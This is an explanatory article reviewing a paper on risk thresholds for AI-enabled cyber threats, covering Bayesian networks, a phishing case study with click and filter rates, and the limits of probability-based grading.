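Another criticism is that developers concentrate on spectacular new abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched network without help, and may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. The proposed remedy is to split each threshold into parts that developers can track separately and to connect each part to several possible attacks. Developers would then not have to guess in advance which catastrophe to plan for.

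The paper suggests combining the parts in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain facts with probabilities attached. Each fact has a box, called a node. An arrow from one box to another means the first fact affects the probability of the second. When someone learns something new about one fact, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

A small network for the water utility might have three boxes in a row. Suppose an attacker using a certain model has a 60% chance of getting through the office network and, from there, a 30% chance of disabling the controllers. If the controllers fail, there is a 50% chance that staff can't run the plant by hand. The chance that the attack causes a serious outage is then 60% × 30% × 50%, or 9%.

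If a laboratory test shows that the chance of disabling the controllers is really 80%, the chance of an outage rises to 24%. If instead a practice run shows that staff would fail to run the plant by hand only 10% of the time, the chance of an outage falls to 1.8%. The laboratory test is evidence about the model and the practice run is evidence about the target, but both change the same figure. This makes a Bayesian network a natural way to combine the two grading methods, although the paper doesn't build one for water systems.

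A network can also include expert opinion where data is missing, by treating an expert's estimate as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks a model will succeed 20% of the time, and the grader gives that estimate the weight of ten attempts. It then counts as two successes in ten. If the model succeeds in eight of ten real attempts, the combined estimate is ten successes in 20, or 50%. The expert's estimate matters less as real attempts accumulate.

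Researchers have used such networks for other rare disasters. The paper cites work on ship collisions and on how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant can set off failures in others. The industrial work is especially relevant to target-based grading, which has to account for failures that spread between services.

### The phishing case

The paper's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get a password or persuade someone to open a malicious file. Phishing is one of the most common ways to break into an organization, but it fits awkwardly into capability grading because it takes little technical skill, and into target grading because the message might go to a hospital or a furniture retailer.

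The researchers reviewed studies of how AI changes phishing and grouped the effects into realistic content, personal targeting, automation and volume. They treated each as a possible part of a network. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages written by human experts, while 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. The same study found that an older Claude model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

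If an attacker sends 1,000 AI-written messages and nobody filters them, about 540 people click. If a filter catches 97.25%, about 28 messages arrive and about 15 people click, far fewer than the 120 who would click on 1,000 unfiltered ordinary messages. This assumes that the filter works as well in an office as it did in the study, and that the messages it misses are no more persuasive than the rest. A developer would need to consider both results, because the 54% click rate alone overstates the danger to organizations with a good filter, and many organizations don't have one.

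The evidence on volume is harder to use. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The researchers thought this might be concerning, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI. Anyone using the count in a network would first have to estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI.

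The paper then sketches a network in which factors such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. The sketch is only an illustration and doesn't estimate the chance that any real model has crossed a threshold. It shows that a vague concern can be broken into measurable parts, but not that an estimate built from those parts would be accurate.

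### Limits of the method

The largest gap is between test scores and probabilities. Capture-the-flag results don't show how likely a model is to get into a water company's office network, and the paper acknowledges that there is no standard method for converting scores into probabilities. Until there is one, two teams could estimate very different probabilities for the same network and arrive at very different tiers.

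Some of the inputs may also be biased. Companies that sell protection against phishing have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and experts disagree about how severe attacks that have never happened would be. A box that allows only success or failure leaves out attacks that partly work, such as one that cuts a plant's output without stopping it. Researchers also have to keep revising the whole diagram as attackers and defenders change their methods.

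A network is hard to check against reality because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to compare it with. The paper suggests several partial checks. Experts can look for missing factors, and researchers can compare the results with those of simulated attack exercises. Researchers can also give the network only the information available before a known incident, such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and see whether it would have predicted the attack. Passing that check would be encouraging, but many badly designed networks could predict one famous incident that their designers already knew about.

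The paper criticizes heat maps, which sort risks into colored cells labeled low, medium or high, as too subjective and too coarse to show small changes in a model's ability. This criticism also applies to the grid design. But a Bayesian network whose probabilities are mostly guesses is subjective too, and its numbers can make it look more precise than it is. A grid's categories are at least obviously rough. A developer with little data might do better to use a grid and publish the reasons for each position, much as FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the ratings behind it.

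Probabilities don't remove the need for a cut-off either. A developer that estimates a 9% chance that a model would cause a serious outage if misused still has to decide whether to release it. If the rule is to hold back any model above 10%, a small change in one estimate can reverse the decision. This cut-off is still better than one based on a test score, because it applies to an outcome that people care about.

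No calculation can show whether 10% is the right number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says that deciding what risk is intolerable is a question for society rather than statistics. It adds that the people exposed to the risk usually don't control it, and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. Under most current frameworks the developer sets the threshold, even though a town that depends on one water plant has a strong interest in where it is set.
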